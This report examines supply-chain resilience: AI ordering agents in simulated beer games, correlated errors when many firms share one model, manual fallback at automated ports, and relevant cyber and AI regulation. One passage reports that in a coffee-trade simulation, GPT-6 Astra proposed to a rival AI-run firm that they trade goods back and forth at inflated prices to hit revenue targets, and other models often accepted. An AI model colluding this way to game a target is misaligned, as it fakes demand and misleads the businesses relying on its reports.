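In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with AI agents and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. The best set-up cut average costs by up to 80%. It used a small model, Qwen-3 4B, with improved instructions, a spending limit and information about what shoppers were buying.

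The choice of model mattered most. With no extra help, Qwen-3 4B agents incurred costs 77% lower than the student teams did, and GPT-5 mini agents 33% lower, while older models incurred roughly twice the students' costs. Telling agents the current week's shopper demand cut costs by 7–38%. The newer models did worse when they were also given five weeks of history and an analysis of it.

Some runs cost far more than these averages. In 30 runs of the same game, GPT-5 mini's mean cost was 3,927 and its worst was 8,644. The reported savings imply that student teams averaged between 5,900 and 6,900, so GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than the average student team's. A company goes through each year only once, so it cannot rely on the average.

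Long and colleagues call this instability "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect compares orders in different weeks of one game. Agent bullwhip compares the same week across many games with identical demand. If *q* is a firm's order in that week, the measure is

variance of *q* across runs ÷ variance of its customer's order across runs

A ratio above 1 means the disagreement between runs grows as orders move up the chain. The term also covers disagreement that grows from week to week at one firm. Qwen-3 4B showed both. Orders varied even when shoppers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the agents' own decisions must have caused the variation.

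### Why votes failed and spending limits worked

Long and colleagues asked the model for each order 10 times, then 100 times, and took the most common answer. Neither made the orders reliable, although this method should have removed most of the variation if it came from random slips.

They attribute this to the model's lack of a stable ordering rule for the votes to settle on. The model overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected goods on the way, and a hundred answers mostly repeat those errors. Voting would also have to remove nearly all the disagreement between answers, because the supply chain magnifies whatever remains. Under the ordering rule in the table, a difference of one case in the retailer's week 1 order becomes 27 cases at the factory.

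A spending limit restrains an agent even when it reasons badly. If the agent runs out of stock and tries to order far too much, the limit blocks the excess before the next firm mistakes it for demand. Long and colleagues limited spending to twice total customer demand, which cut the cost of Qwen-3 4B's worst run by 45% and roughly halved the spread between its runs. The benefit in an ordinary run is less certain, because the paper gives the drop in the model's average cost as 3% in one place and 22% in another.

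The researchers could easily set the limit because they knew total demand in advance. Real firms don't have that information, and a limit based on last year's sales could block a sensible order during a genuine surge in demand.

Further training helped most, lowering the mean cost from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play groups of simulated games, then adjusted it to favour decisions that had led to lower costs than others in the same group. They trained one model on the experience of all four firms, then had a separate copy run each firm using only the information available to that firm.

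Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs left the supply chain worse off than no training. Real supply chains are closer to this case, because a retailer and its suppliers are separate companies with reasons to keep their costs private. The successful method also requires every firm to run the same model, which is itself a risk.

### When a storm warning raised costs

Joo and colleagues tested whether agents could make good use of a warning that a typhoon might close an import port. In their version of the game, an importer replaces the distributor, and the port lies between the importer and an overseas factory. Seven days before the storm's expected arrival, all four firms learned that the port had a 50% chance of closing. Four days later, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The port closed as often as the warnings predicted.

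A closure lasted three days and cut the importer off from about 12 units of supply, so a 50% chance of closure meant an expected loss of about 6 units. When simple formulas placed the orders, the cheapest response was for the importer alone to add about half that amount, which saved only about 1% of the chain's costs.

Warnings raised the average cost of the chain for all four AI models. The last column compares the extra orders the models placed when the update pointed towards a closure with the extra orders set by a formula that covered the importer's whole expected loss.

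| Model running all four firms | Cost in normal weather | Rise in cost caused by warnings | Extra orders, as a multiple of the formula's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 17 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 26 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 62 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 169 | 2.4 |

The rise was statistically significant only for the two Claude models, whose chains paid more on all ten demand patterns. Terra's chain paid more on five of the ten, which could easily be chance.

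Much of the trouble came from firms the port did not supply directly. In three of the four chains, retailers and wholesalers also stocked up noticeably, which could draw goods away from the importer, the one firm a closure would cut off. When a closure followed a 70% warning, the Sonnet importer's backlog was three times what it would have been without a warning. Sonnet's agents also gave little weight to goods already on order, and its importer ordered more while the port was shut, when nothing could arrive.

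False alarms caused 44% to 90% of the losses, depending on the model. But even when the port did close, no chain gained on average.

Not all of this is due to AI. When Joo and colleagues had all four firms follow the formula that covered the expected loss, warnings raised its costs by 63. Firms preparing separately for the same event can interfere with each other whoever places the orders, and the experiment did not compare AI agents with people.

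In normal weather, none of the four models produced a bullwhip effect. Orders at every firm varied less than shoppers' demand, whereas the factory's orders varied almost four times as much under a rule based on Sterman's human players. A closure without warning also cost the AI chains less than the formula's chain. The Claude chains in particular held more stock, although better forecasts may tempt firms to hold less. The extra stock cushioned the closure but was expensive the rest of the time, and Sonnet's chain cost 77% more than the formula's in normal weather.

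### Identical games that differed seventeenfold

Orders swung far more in *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), which tested three small models in an adapted classroom factory game. One agent ran each of the four companies for 12 periods. The variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand for the retailer and 13 to 179 times for the supplier. Customers still received at least 94% of what they ordered in every game.

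Most of the swings came from ordering in batches. One retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units while its customers wanted about 12 each period. Batches make sense when every order has a fixed cost, such as hiring a truck, but the game had no such cost. A textbook formula also produced large swings, around 6 times demand at the retailer and 41 times at the supplier, so the game's rules explain part of the effect.

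Amar then repeated the games with two of the models, using the same demand and settings. In one game with GPT-6 Luna, the supplier's orders varied 8 times as much as demand on the first run and 134 times as much on the second. A fire at the supplier appeared to barely affect the factory's swings in the first set of games, but to make them about six times larger in the repeat. Failed calls to the model had distorted some games in the first set, but not those with the fire.

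Three demand patterns are too few to show how a particular model responds to a disruption. The repeats support the weaker conclusion that both models amplified demand more than a firm that passes on the orders it receives unchanged would.

When a model returned no answer, the software recorded an order of zero units. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first 288 decisions. A company could easily build the same flaw into its own purchasing system. An outage at its AI provider would then look to its suppliers like a collapse in demand, and the catch-up orders afterwards would look like a boom.

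### What simulated chains leave out

None of these experiments used orders from a working company. Each simulated a single product, with one firm at each stage of the supply chain. A real retailer sells thousands of products, can change suppliers or cancel an order, and may employ a planner who would question an order ten times the usual size. Many firms would probably keep a formula for routine orders and use agents only for exceptions. But sea freight takes weeks, compared with two days in the simulated typhoon chain, and longer delays tend to make the bullwhip effect worse.

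Results from small models are also a poor guide to how large ones behave. Long and colleagues' main results come from models that were small or already dated by late 2026. Amar used cheap models at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model works through a problem before answering. Joo and colleagues used newer models, but also at low effort.

More capable models did well in a simulated coffee trade. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) tested eight models, which took turns running one roasting company among six AI-run firms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned about $15,900 over 90 simulated days, compared with $3,200 for a set of fixed rules. Three models earned less than the fixed rules.

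Sonnet 5.5 was the best model in the coffee trade, where it ran at maximum effort and had to maximise one firm's profit. It was the worst in the typhoon game, where it ran at low effort and had to minimise the whole chain's costs. A good score on a business test is weak evidence of how a model will order when a port closes.

Longer tests have favoured simple rules. *AutoVend* (2026) simulated 20 vending sites over 180 days, and four of its five agents did worse than a rule-based method of stock control. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models run a supermarket for 180 days, and only a few kept it going to the end. On this evidence, a company with a working formula for routine restocking has little reason to replace it with an AI agent.

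Agents may also place orders unrelated to customer demand. When Sugiura and colleagues gave two rival roasters a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed selling goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could record sales. Sonnet 5.5 refused every such offer, but other models often accepted. In a real supply chain, a manufacturer that mistook those sales for demand would make goods nobody wanted.

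### When many firms rely on one model

Suppose 100 shops buy kettles from the same factory, and each shop's daily forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 60 kettles. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the error in total orders has a standard deviation of 600. If all the shops use one model and make the same mistake, the standard deviation is 6,000, which is much harder for the factory to absorb. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two shops raises it from 600 to about 1,980.

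Computer scientists call reliance on a shared algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's 2021 analysis found that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave the group worse off than independent judges who make more mistakes would. Later researchers extended the concern to the large models on which many companies build their products, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). Two firms could buy ordering software from rival suppliers without knowing that both products run on the same model.

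Shared models also weaken checks inside a single firm. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on one model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like confirmation. They also describe a hypothetical case in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K" on a chart as "105K", and other agents then buy materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks for ten times the real demand. A second agent checking the chart might well catch the error, but it is less likely to if it runs on the same model.

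AI agents routing cargo may all choose the same alternative. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city. When players were rewarded for matching each other's answers, two copies of one model agreed 72% of the time and two people agreed 31% of the time. When they were rewarded for giving different answers, copies agreed 27% of the time and people 4%. Pairing different models reduced agreement, but telling a model that it faced an identical copy had little effect.

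In the earlier example of a port that closes for a week, four neighbouring ports could absorb its 80 containers an hour if they shared them equally. If every shipper's agent picked the same neighbour, that port would receive 160 containers an hour but could handle only 100. Its queue would reach 10,080 containers by the end of the week and take three more weeks to clear, while the other three ports had spare capacity.

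Real routing programs are unlikely to converge so completely, because they can compare queues and freight rates. The players in the experiment had no such information to lead them to different choices. But a queue becomes visible only after ships start to arrive, and by then other ships have committed to the same port.

### An analogy from financial markets

Shared behaviour can help or harm, depending on the information behind it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models traded more alike in a simulated stock market, even after allowing for their common response to mispriced shares. With accurate information, replacing random traders with AI brought prices closer to the share's true value. When every AI trader received the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

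The freight equivalent would be every importer's agent receiving the same false report of a port closure at once. The comparison is loose, because a trader can reverse a purchase in seconds, while a container may be at sea for weeks. Accurate information may also protect freight less well than it protects finance, since the typhoon warnings gave accurate odds and still raised costs. Ross and colleagues leave open whether their results apply outside finance.

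### Which replies carry over from hiring and lending

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture does less harm than its opponents suppose. Raghavan had helped to formalise the worry about monoculture in 2021. The paper is mainly about hiring, with some discussion of lending, and its replies to opponents apply unevenly to freight.

Their point that people also make correlated mistakes applies here too. Human players of the beer game overlook goods on order in much the same way as one another, and planners at different companies read the same news. A shared model should therefore be compared with human planners whose habits are partly shared. It could even be an improvement if its errors were much smaller, and one correction could fix it everywhere.

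They also argue that a shared algorithm need not shut more people out. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without a job whether employers use one algorithm or many, and lenders likewise have a roughly fixed amount to lend. Freight has some similar limits. Once a ship or a gate's booking system is full, the next customer has to choose another, even if the model ranks the full one first. But nothing stops 100 shops from doubling their orders, and a port without firm bookings can attract far more ships than it can serve. In those cases the harm comes from the total number of orders or ships, which a shared mistake can increase.

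They also point to market forces. An employer gains by finding good candidates whom its rivals' algorithm overlooked, and a shipper likewise gains by finding a quieter port. This incentive should work for decisions that firms repeat over months, such as choosing a regular supplier. It works less well in the first days of an unexpected closure, when shippers must commit before they can see what others have done. Each ship in a queue also delays the ones behind it, and its owner does not pay for that delay. Shared models are therefore most worrying just after a sudden event that everyone hears about at once.

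Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining many algorithms into one. In their hiring simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged several independent estimates chose better candidates than the separate algorithms did. Averaging different demand forecasts should likewise help shops. Voting failed in Long and colleagues' study, but that is not evidence against averaging different forecasts, because all 100 answers came from one model.

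Even an excellent routing model creates a queue if it recommends the same port to everyone. A shared planner with access to every booking could divide the ships among the four ports, perhaps better than independent shippers would. But competitors would have to give it their data, and it would become a single point of failure and control.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection that monoculture limits exploration the most persuasive. If a shared algorithm stops recommending an option after a few bad results, nobody tries it again or finds out that it was good. They prove that, in a simple model, separate algorithms are more likely than a shared one to identify the better of two options in the long run. In freight, a small port could drop out of every agent's recommendations after one bad week. Some cargo would return to it when other ports were full, just as employers who lose their first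 choice have to hire someone else. A shipper that wants a dependable fallback could also send a few containers a month through the small port, even when the model recommends against it.

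## Working by hand when the automation fails

Fallback throughput is the share of normal cargo a site can still handle when its automation is off. In a four-day outage, a port that handles 30% by hand builds up a backlog of 2.8 days of cargo instead of four. With 25% spare capacity after the outage, it clears this in about 11 days instead of 16. Total waiting time falls by nearly half, because fewer containers wait and the queue ends sooner.

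### What manual work needs

To hand over the container of kettles without its usual software, a terminal needs four things at once:

- people who can still do the job
- machines that a person can drive
- a record of where the container is, on paper or on a computer that works offline
- someone with the authority to release it.

The scarcest of these limits how much traffic can be handled by hand. If a terminal has enough drivers for 60% of its normal traffic but only enough clerks to check release papers for 20%, it can handle only 20%, and training more drivers would not raise that.

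When the terminal operating system fails at a terminal with drivers, a supervisor can still send them to a stack by radio. Semi-automated terminals have drivers who move containers between the yard and the quay. The driverless vehicles at fully automated terminals often have no cab or steering wheel. A technician can usually move one with a handheld controller, which is good enough to clear a blocked lane but far too slow to unload a ship.

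Many automated yard cranes have no cab either. An operator can steer them from a desk, as at Yangshan, but only while the network and the cranes' own controls work. A terminal built this way could have almost no fallback throughput, however skilled its staff. It could hire ordinary tractors and drivers if the yard has room for them and its safety systems allow people in.

### How Norsk Hydro made metal by hand

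The best-documented return to manual work comes from manufacturing, after a cyberattack hit the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro on 19 March 2019. Most of its divisions, including the smelters, kept production close to normal with what Hydro calls "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures".

Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders, did much worse. Two days after the attack it was running at 50% of capacity, according to Insurance Journal. After a week, most of the division was at 70–80%, but its Building Systems unit was almost at a standstill, according to AlCircle's *Hydro's Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity*. Hydro put the cost of the first week at 300–350 million kroner, or about $40 million. Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019) reported that after five weeks the division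 had reached about 85% of normal output but still relied on workarounds.

Manual throughput can therefore rise during an outage as staff find better ways to work. Engineers were also restoring Hydro's computers during those weeks, so manual work does not explain the whole recovery.

The difference between the divisions probably comes from their products. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, while an extrusion plant makes particular shapes for particular customers. A container terminal is more like the extrusion plant, because each customer wants one specific box.

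Making the metal was also easier than delivering it. A rival producer told Argus that Hydro could not ship metal because it had lost access to customers' order numbers and addresses. The rival may have been biased, but Claims Journal (2019) reported in early April that invoicing was still delayed when most production was at or near normal.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

Hydro's staff knew how to run their plants without the computers. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this knowledge tends to disappear. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. But automation takes away the practice that maintains people's skills, and running a process that has gone wrong takes more skill than usual.

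A person who takes over also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called to a sudden failure does not have that time. People cannot prepare by watching a screen either, because even motivated observers cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

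The first staff of an automated plant may cope when the automation fails, since many of them once did the work by hand, but their successors have never done it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely have to step in.

Her argument applies less to safety in ports than in aircraft. A crew cannot stop an aircraft in flight to work out what to do, but terminal staff can usually stop the cranes. She accepted that automatic shutdown is the simple answer where stopping is easy and cheap. Stopping a port is easy but not cheap, so the loss of manual skill mostly threatens how much cargo the port can move when the automation fails.

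### Skill loss in pilots and doctors

Measurements of skill loss come mainly from aviation. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had 57 pilots land by hand after a scripted fault disabled the autopilot. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains (26%) strayed outside the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers (7%). The captains had over four times as many flying hours but averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers.

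The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of practice may not explain the whole gap. *Flying the Needles* (2016) partly addressed this by testing 126 captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots again did worse, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

Thinking skills may fade faster than manual skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found that 16 Boeing 747 pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, but only one navigated without a significant error when the flight computer was unavailable. When the researchers gave the pilots a faulty altimeter and turned off the warnings, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude.

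If the same holds in ports, a former crane driver would soon regain the feel of the hoist, but a planner who had to work out by hand where 2,000 containers should go would struggle more. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, encourages airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand.

Evidence about AI is newer and less consistent. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. The clinics switched the AI off on some days, and in the three months after its introduction, the doctors found at least one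 adenoma in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

The study was not randomised. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The clinics also did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, partly because Poland had suspended a screening programme.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they started using AI and 30.0% after they stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop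 using it altogether.

That would not help a port much, because staff in a four-day outage were using the automation the day before it began, which makes them more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones. Neither study's figures can be applied to cranes, because the doctors still did examinations themselves, whereas staff at a fully automated terminal may not have driven anything for years.

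### When every car asks for help at once

Many automated sites rely on a few remote operators to help machines that get stuck, and too many requests at once can overwhelm them. This happened with Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person before going. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests piled up, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

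Waymo (2026) reported to California's regulator that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 taxis had stalled, which seems to confuse stops with cars. It also reported that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

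Waymo said that requests surged at about 5 pm and that it suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Another car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

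Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Requesting help was a sensible precaution when one car could not determine what to do, but it became a problem when hundreds of cars did so at the same time.

In a yard with 100 driverless vehicles, each might need three minutes of an operator's help every ten hours, at random times. That is ten requests an hour, or 30 minutes of work, so two operators would be busy only a quarter of the time. If one fault stopped all 100 vehicles together, the same two operators would have 300 minutes of work and would need two and a half hours to get every vehicle moving. Doing it within 15 minutes would take 20 operators, and 18 of them would have almost nothing to do on a normal day.

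Waymo (2026) reports that it had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026. That allows about 1.4 minutes of help per car per hour, which is plenty when few cars need it.

Waymo has since tried to reduce the number of requests its cars send. An alert now warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals, and the company can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer. A port could prepare similar standing instructions for a lost satellite signal or a failed gate camera. But such instructions work only for failures that someone has foreseen. A port also needs a way to halt its fleet before stuck vehicles block the working ones.

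### Whether to keep the drivers

Dockworkers' unions say ports should keep people who can do the work. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days over pay and automation. Its leaders argue that automation destroys jobs and exposes ports to cyberattacks without making them faster. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and protects jobs when employers bring in other new machinery.

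The unions have a good point about outages, since a terminal with no drivers and no cabs can do little by hand when its systems fail. They also want to protect well-paid jobs, which is a reasonable aim but does not depend on how often computers fail.

Operators argue first that automation is safer because it keeps people away from moving machines and hanging loads. That is also a reason against improvising manual work when the automation fails. Sending out-of-practice drivers into a yard designed for driverless vehicles could get someone killed, so the operator would have to stop every automated machine nearby.

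The financial evidence for automation is mixed. A 2018 McKinsey survey found that automated ports had cut operating costs by 15–35%, but their productivity had fallen by 7–15%. Employers can also point out that people cause stoppages. The 2024 strike closed container ports from Maine to Texas, many more than Transnet and DP World shut after they were hit by cyberattacks.

The objection to idle labour is harder to answer. Suppose a terminal handles 5,000 TEU a day, each carrying $10,000 worth of goods, and each day's delay costs 1% of the cargo's value, as Verschuur and colleagues assumed. Working by hand at 30% of normal throughput would then save about $9.4 million in a four-day outage. With one such outage every five years, the saving averages $1.9 million a year, enough to pay 19 people $100,000 each. If the cargo were worth five times as much, the saving would cover 94 people.

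Nineteen people could not handle 30% of that terminal's traffic, so at the lower value a workforce kept only for outages would cost more than it saved. The terminal would also pay the wages, while its customers would receive most of the benefit. By Bainbridge's argument, drivers who had spent years waiting for an outage would be out of practice when it came.

It is better to give people other work and have them drive the machines regularly. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Maintenance staff could run one block of the yard by hand each week, if the machines there allow it.

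### Offline records and a simpler control system

An offline copy of the yard plan is probably the cheapest improvement. A terminal could send the position of every container to a separate computer that accepts new records but does not let anyone alter old ones. If Yangshan made a copy every 15 minutes, at most about 225 TEU would be missing from it or listed in the wrong place. The copy should also list which containers customs has released and who may collect them. Staff would still need a phone line to customs to learn of later releases.

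A list is not enough for terminals whose cranes have no cabs. These terminals could use a second, simpler control system that accepts typed jobs, such as moving one container from a stack to a truck, and sends them to the cranes without trying to find the best order. It would be slow, but it might move far more containers than technicians with handheld controllers could. Bainbridge mentioned a similar idea for control rooms, in which the most important readings reach the operator through direct wiring and software supplies only the detail.

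The second system should share as little as possible with the first, including its supplier, login accounts and security software. It gives attackers another way in, so the terminal might keep it disconnected until it is needed. It would not help if the fault were in the cranes' own controllers.

An operator can test a terminal's manual procedures by switching off the main system for a few hours on a quiet day and counting the containers that still move. The test measures the terminal's fallback throughput and gives staff some practice. With 25% spare capacity, the terminal would clear the backlog from a four-hour test within a day.

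## What laws and standards require, and what they leave out

When a port's systems fail, its operator pays for repairs and loses business, but its customers may bear most of the cost of late cargo. The operator therefore has too little reason to prevent outages. Suppose an outage would cost a terminal $2 million and its customers $8 million, which is roughly how losses from NotPetya were split between the firms it damaged and their customers. A standby system that costs $500,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of an outage from 20% to 10%. On average, it would save the terminal and its customers a total of $1 million a year, but only $200,000 of that would go to the terminal, so the terminal doesn't buy it.

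The case for regulation depends on how much of the loss falls on others. If the customers lost only as much as the terminal, the standby system would save them $400,000 combined, which is less than it costs. Jaguar Land Rover's shutdown was closer to this case, since the carmaker was expected to bear over half the cost.

Thousands of importers could in theory pay the terminal to buy the standby system, but each would gain only a little and would prefer the others to pay. They may also be unable to recover their losses afterwards, because contracts often contain force majeure clauses like the one Transnet used. A software supplier that serves many ports has the same weak incentive on a larger scale.

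Firms do protect their own business. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) cites a 2022 survey in which 68% of port facilities paid for penetration tests, where hired experts try to break in. The Coast Guard argues for a rule because, as White House economists wrote in 2018, "no single private entity faces the full costs of the adverse cyber events".

Most rules require each firm to protect itself. That makes each port fail less often, but two ports can still fail together if they buy their standby systems from the same supplier. Preventing that requires a duty that covers the whole network, so someone has to examine both ports together.

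### The US Coast Guard's rule

The Coast Guard's rule took effect on 16 July 2025 and covers about 3,700 port and offshore facilities and 11,222 US-flagged vessels. It does not cover the roughly 11,500 foreign-flagged ships that visit the United States each year, though they must still report a cyber incident that could endanger a ship or port.

Operators have had to report serious cyber incidents since the Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule took effect, and to train staff since January 2026. By 16 July 2027 they must name a cybersecurity officer, assess their weaknesses and submit a security plan. The Coast Guard asked in 2025 whether to give US-flagged vessels two to five more years, but the 2027 deadline was unchanged in September 2026, according to MarineLink's *As USCG Cyber Rules Loom, Assessing Security Risks of Crew Connectivity* (2026).

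The plan must cover passwords, access rights, separating office computers from machine controllers, and taking controllers off the public internet unless they need it to work. Separate directives deal with Chinese-made cranes.

The rules cover suppliers only through their customers. An operator must consider security when choosing a supplier, arrange for the supplier to report flaws and incidents, and monitor the supplier's remote connections. One commenter asked who was accountable for systems that a supplier fully manages, since changing them might affect the warranty. The Coast Guard replied that the owner is ultimately responsible. This gives the owner a reason to negotiate with suppliers, but a small terminal has little bargaining power with a large software company.

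The rule also requires operators to test their backups frequently, hold two drills a year and run one larger exercise. The exercise can be a discussion around a table, so an operator could comply without finding out how many containers its staff can move by hand.

The Coast Guard expects to spend 40 hours reviewing each facility's first plan, or nearly 150,000 hours in total, equivalent to more than 70 people working full time for a year. Facilities can keep operating under a submitted plan while they wait for the review. In *Coast Guard Establishes Office of Maritime Cybersecurity Policy*, Lennon (2026) reported that the Coast Guard had also created a central office for maritime cybersecurity policy by September 2026.

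### Europe's two directives

The EU divides the subject between two directives, which member countries write into national law. NIS2 covers cybersecurity and applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations. Its list of sectors includes ports, shipping companies and railways, as well as cloud providers, data centres and firms that manage other companies' computers. Road hauliers and general warehouses are not on the list, although a food wholesaler's warehouse may be. Many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for adopting NIS2.

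NIS2 requires backups, recovery plans and attention to the security of direct suppliers. After a significant incident, an organisation must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. Because the supplier requirement is limited to direct suppliers, it can leave out risks further up the supply chain. Toro TMS's messages to truck drivers failed in 2025 because its messaging supplier relied on AWS, and a haulier that checked only Toro would have missed that dependency.

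The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers other hazards, such as storms, sabotage and accidents. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations it binds. The Maritime Executive's *EU Implements New Critical Infrastructure Risk System* gives gas terminals and heavily used docks as maritime examples. An organisation has ten months from notification to assess its risks and prepare a plan, so in December 2026 the first plans were not due for months.

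Governments must consider market share, other sectors' dependence and whether users have alternatives when they choose these organisations. These criteria are close to the definition of a chokepoint. The organisations must also assess how far they and other sectors depend on one another. But the directive leaves cybersecurity to NIS2, which mostly covers each firm's own security. Neither law is well suited to a cyberattack that spreads through several firms' customers.

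### Rules for AI and autonomous ships

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which need risk management, human oversight and protection against errors and attacks. These include AI used as a safety component in certain critical infrastructure. Changes that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these components from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted the necessary technical standards to be ready first.

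The scope matters more to ports than the delay. The infrastructure category lists digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not ports, railways or warehouses. A program that stops a crane when someone walks underneath could still count as a product's safety component. The program that decides where every container goes probably would not, although its failure could stop the terminal. An AI agent that orders too much stock probably would not either.

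The Act does apply directly to some shared suppliers. Since August 2025, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess "systemic risks", which the Act defines to include harm that can spread widely through the businesses using a model. That could cover many freight firms making the same mistake, but only if regulators decided the mistake was serious enough.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The code also applies to remotely operated ships, even those with crew aboard, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. It has been available for voluntary use since 1 July 2026. IMO expects a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032, according to its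 *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026).

The code covers navigation, cybersecurity and remote control centres, and it keeps the master responsible for the ship even when ashore. Drafts required each ship to have a safe condition to enter if it could no longer operate as planned. That protects the ship and others nearby, but if one control centre failed and a hundred ships stopped safely, the disruption would still be serious.

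AI in industrial machinery is subject to guidance but no binding code. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The risks CISA names include models that drift over time and the bypassing of safety processes. The agencies recommend that people approve potentially dangerous actions and that AI systems be able to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations" (quoted in Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems*).

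Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people may start to rubber-stamp whatever the AI suggests. A supervisor who approves 300 container moves a shift is unlikely to examine each one.

### Four tests

The table shows whether each measure covers shared suppliers, limits dependence on any one of them, requires a tested fallback, and addresses how disruption spreads between firms.

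| Measure and status in December 2026 | Shared suppliers | Limit on concentration | Tested fallback | Spread between firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard rule: partly in effect, plans due July 2027 | Through their customers | None | Tested backups, but no test of moving cargo by hand | Port-wide exercises are optional |
| NIS2: in force, national adoption late in many countries | Cloud and managed service firms directly, others through customers | None | Backups and recovery plans | EU bodies may assess critical supply chains |
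| Critical-entities directive: designation deadline passed, first plans due in 2027 | Only those that governments designate | None, but market share affects designation | Recovery measures and alternative supply chains | Yes, but it leaves cybersecurity to NIS2 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties due December 2027 and August 2028 | Makers of high-risk systems and the most capable models | None | Human oversight for high-risk systems | Partly, for the most capable models |
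| Autonomous ships code: voluntary | Includes remote control centres | None | For the ship, not the flow of cargo | Not its purpose |
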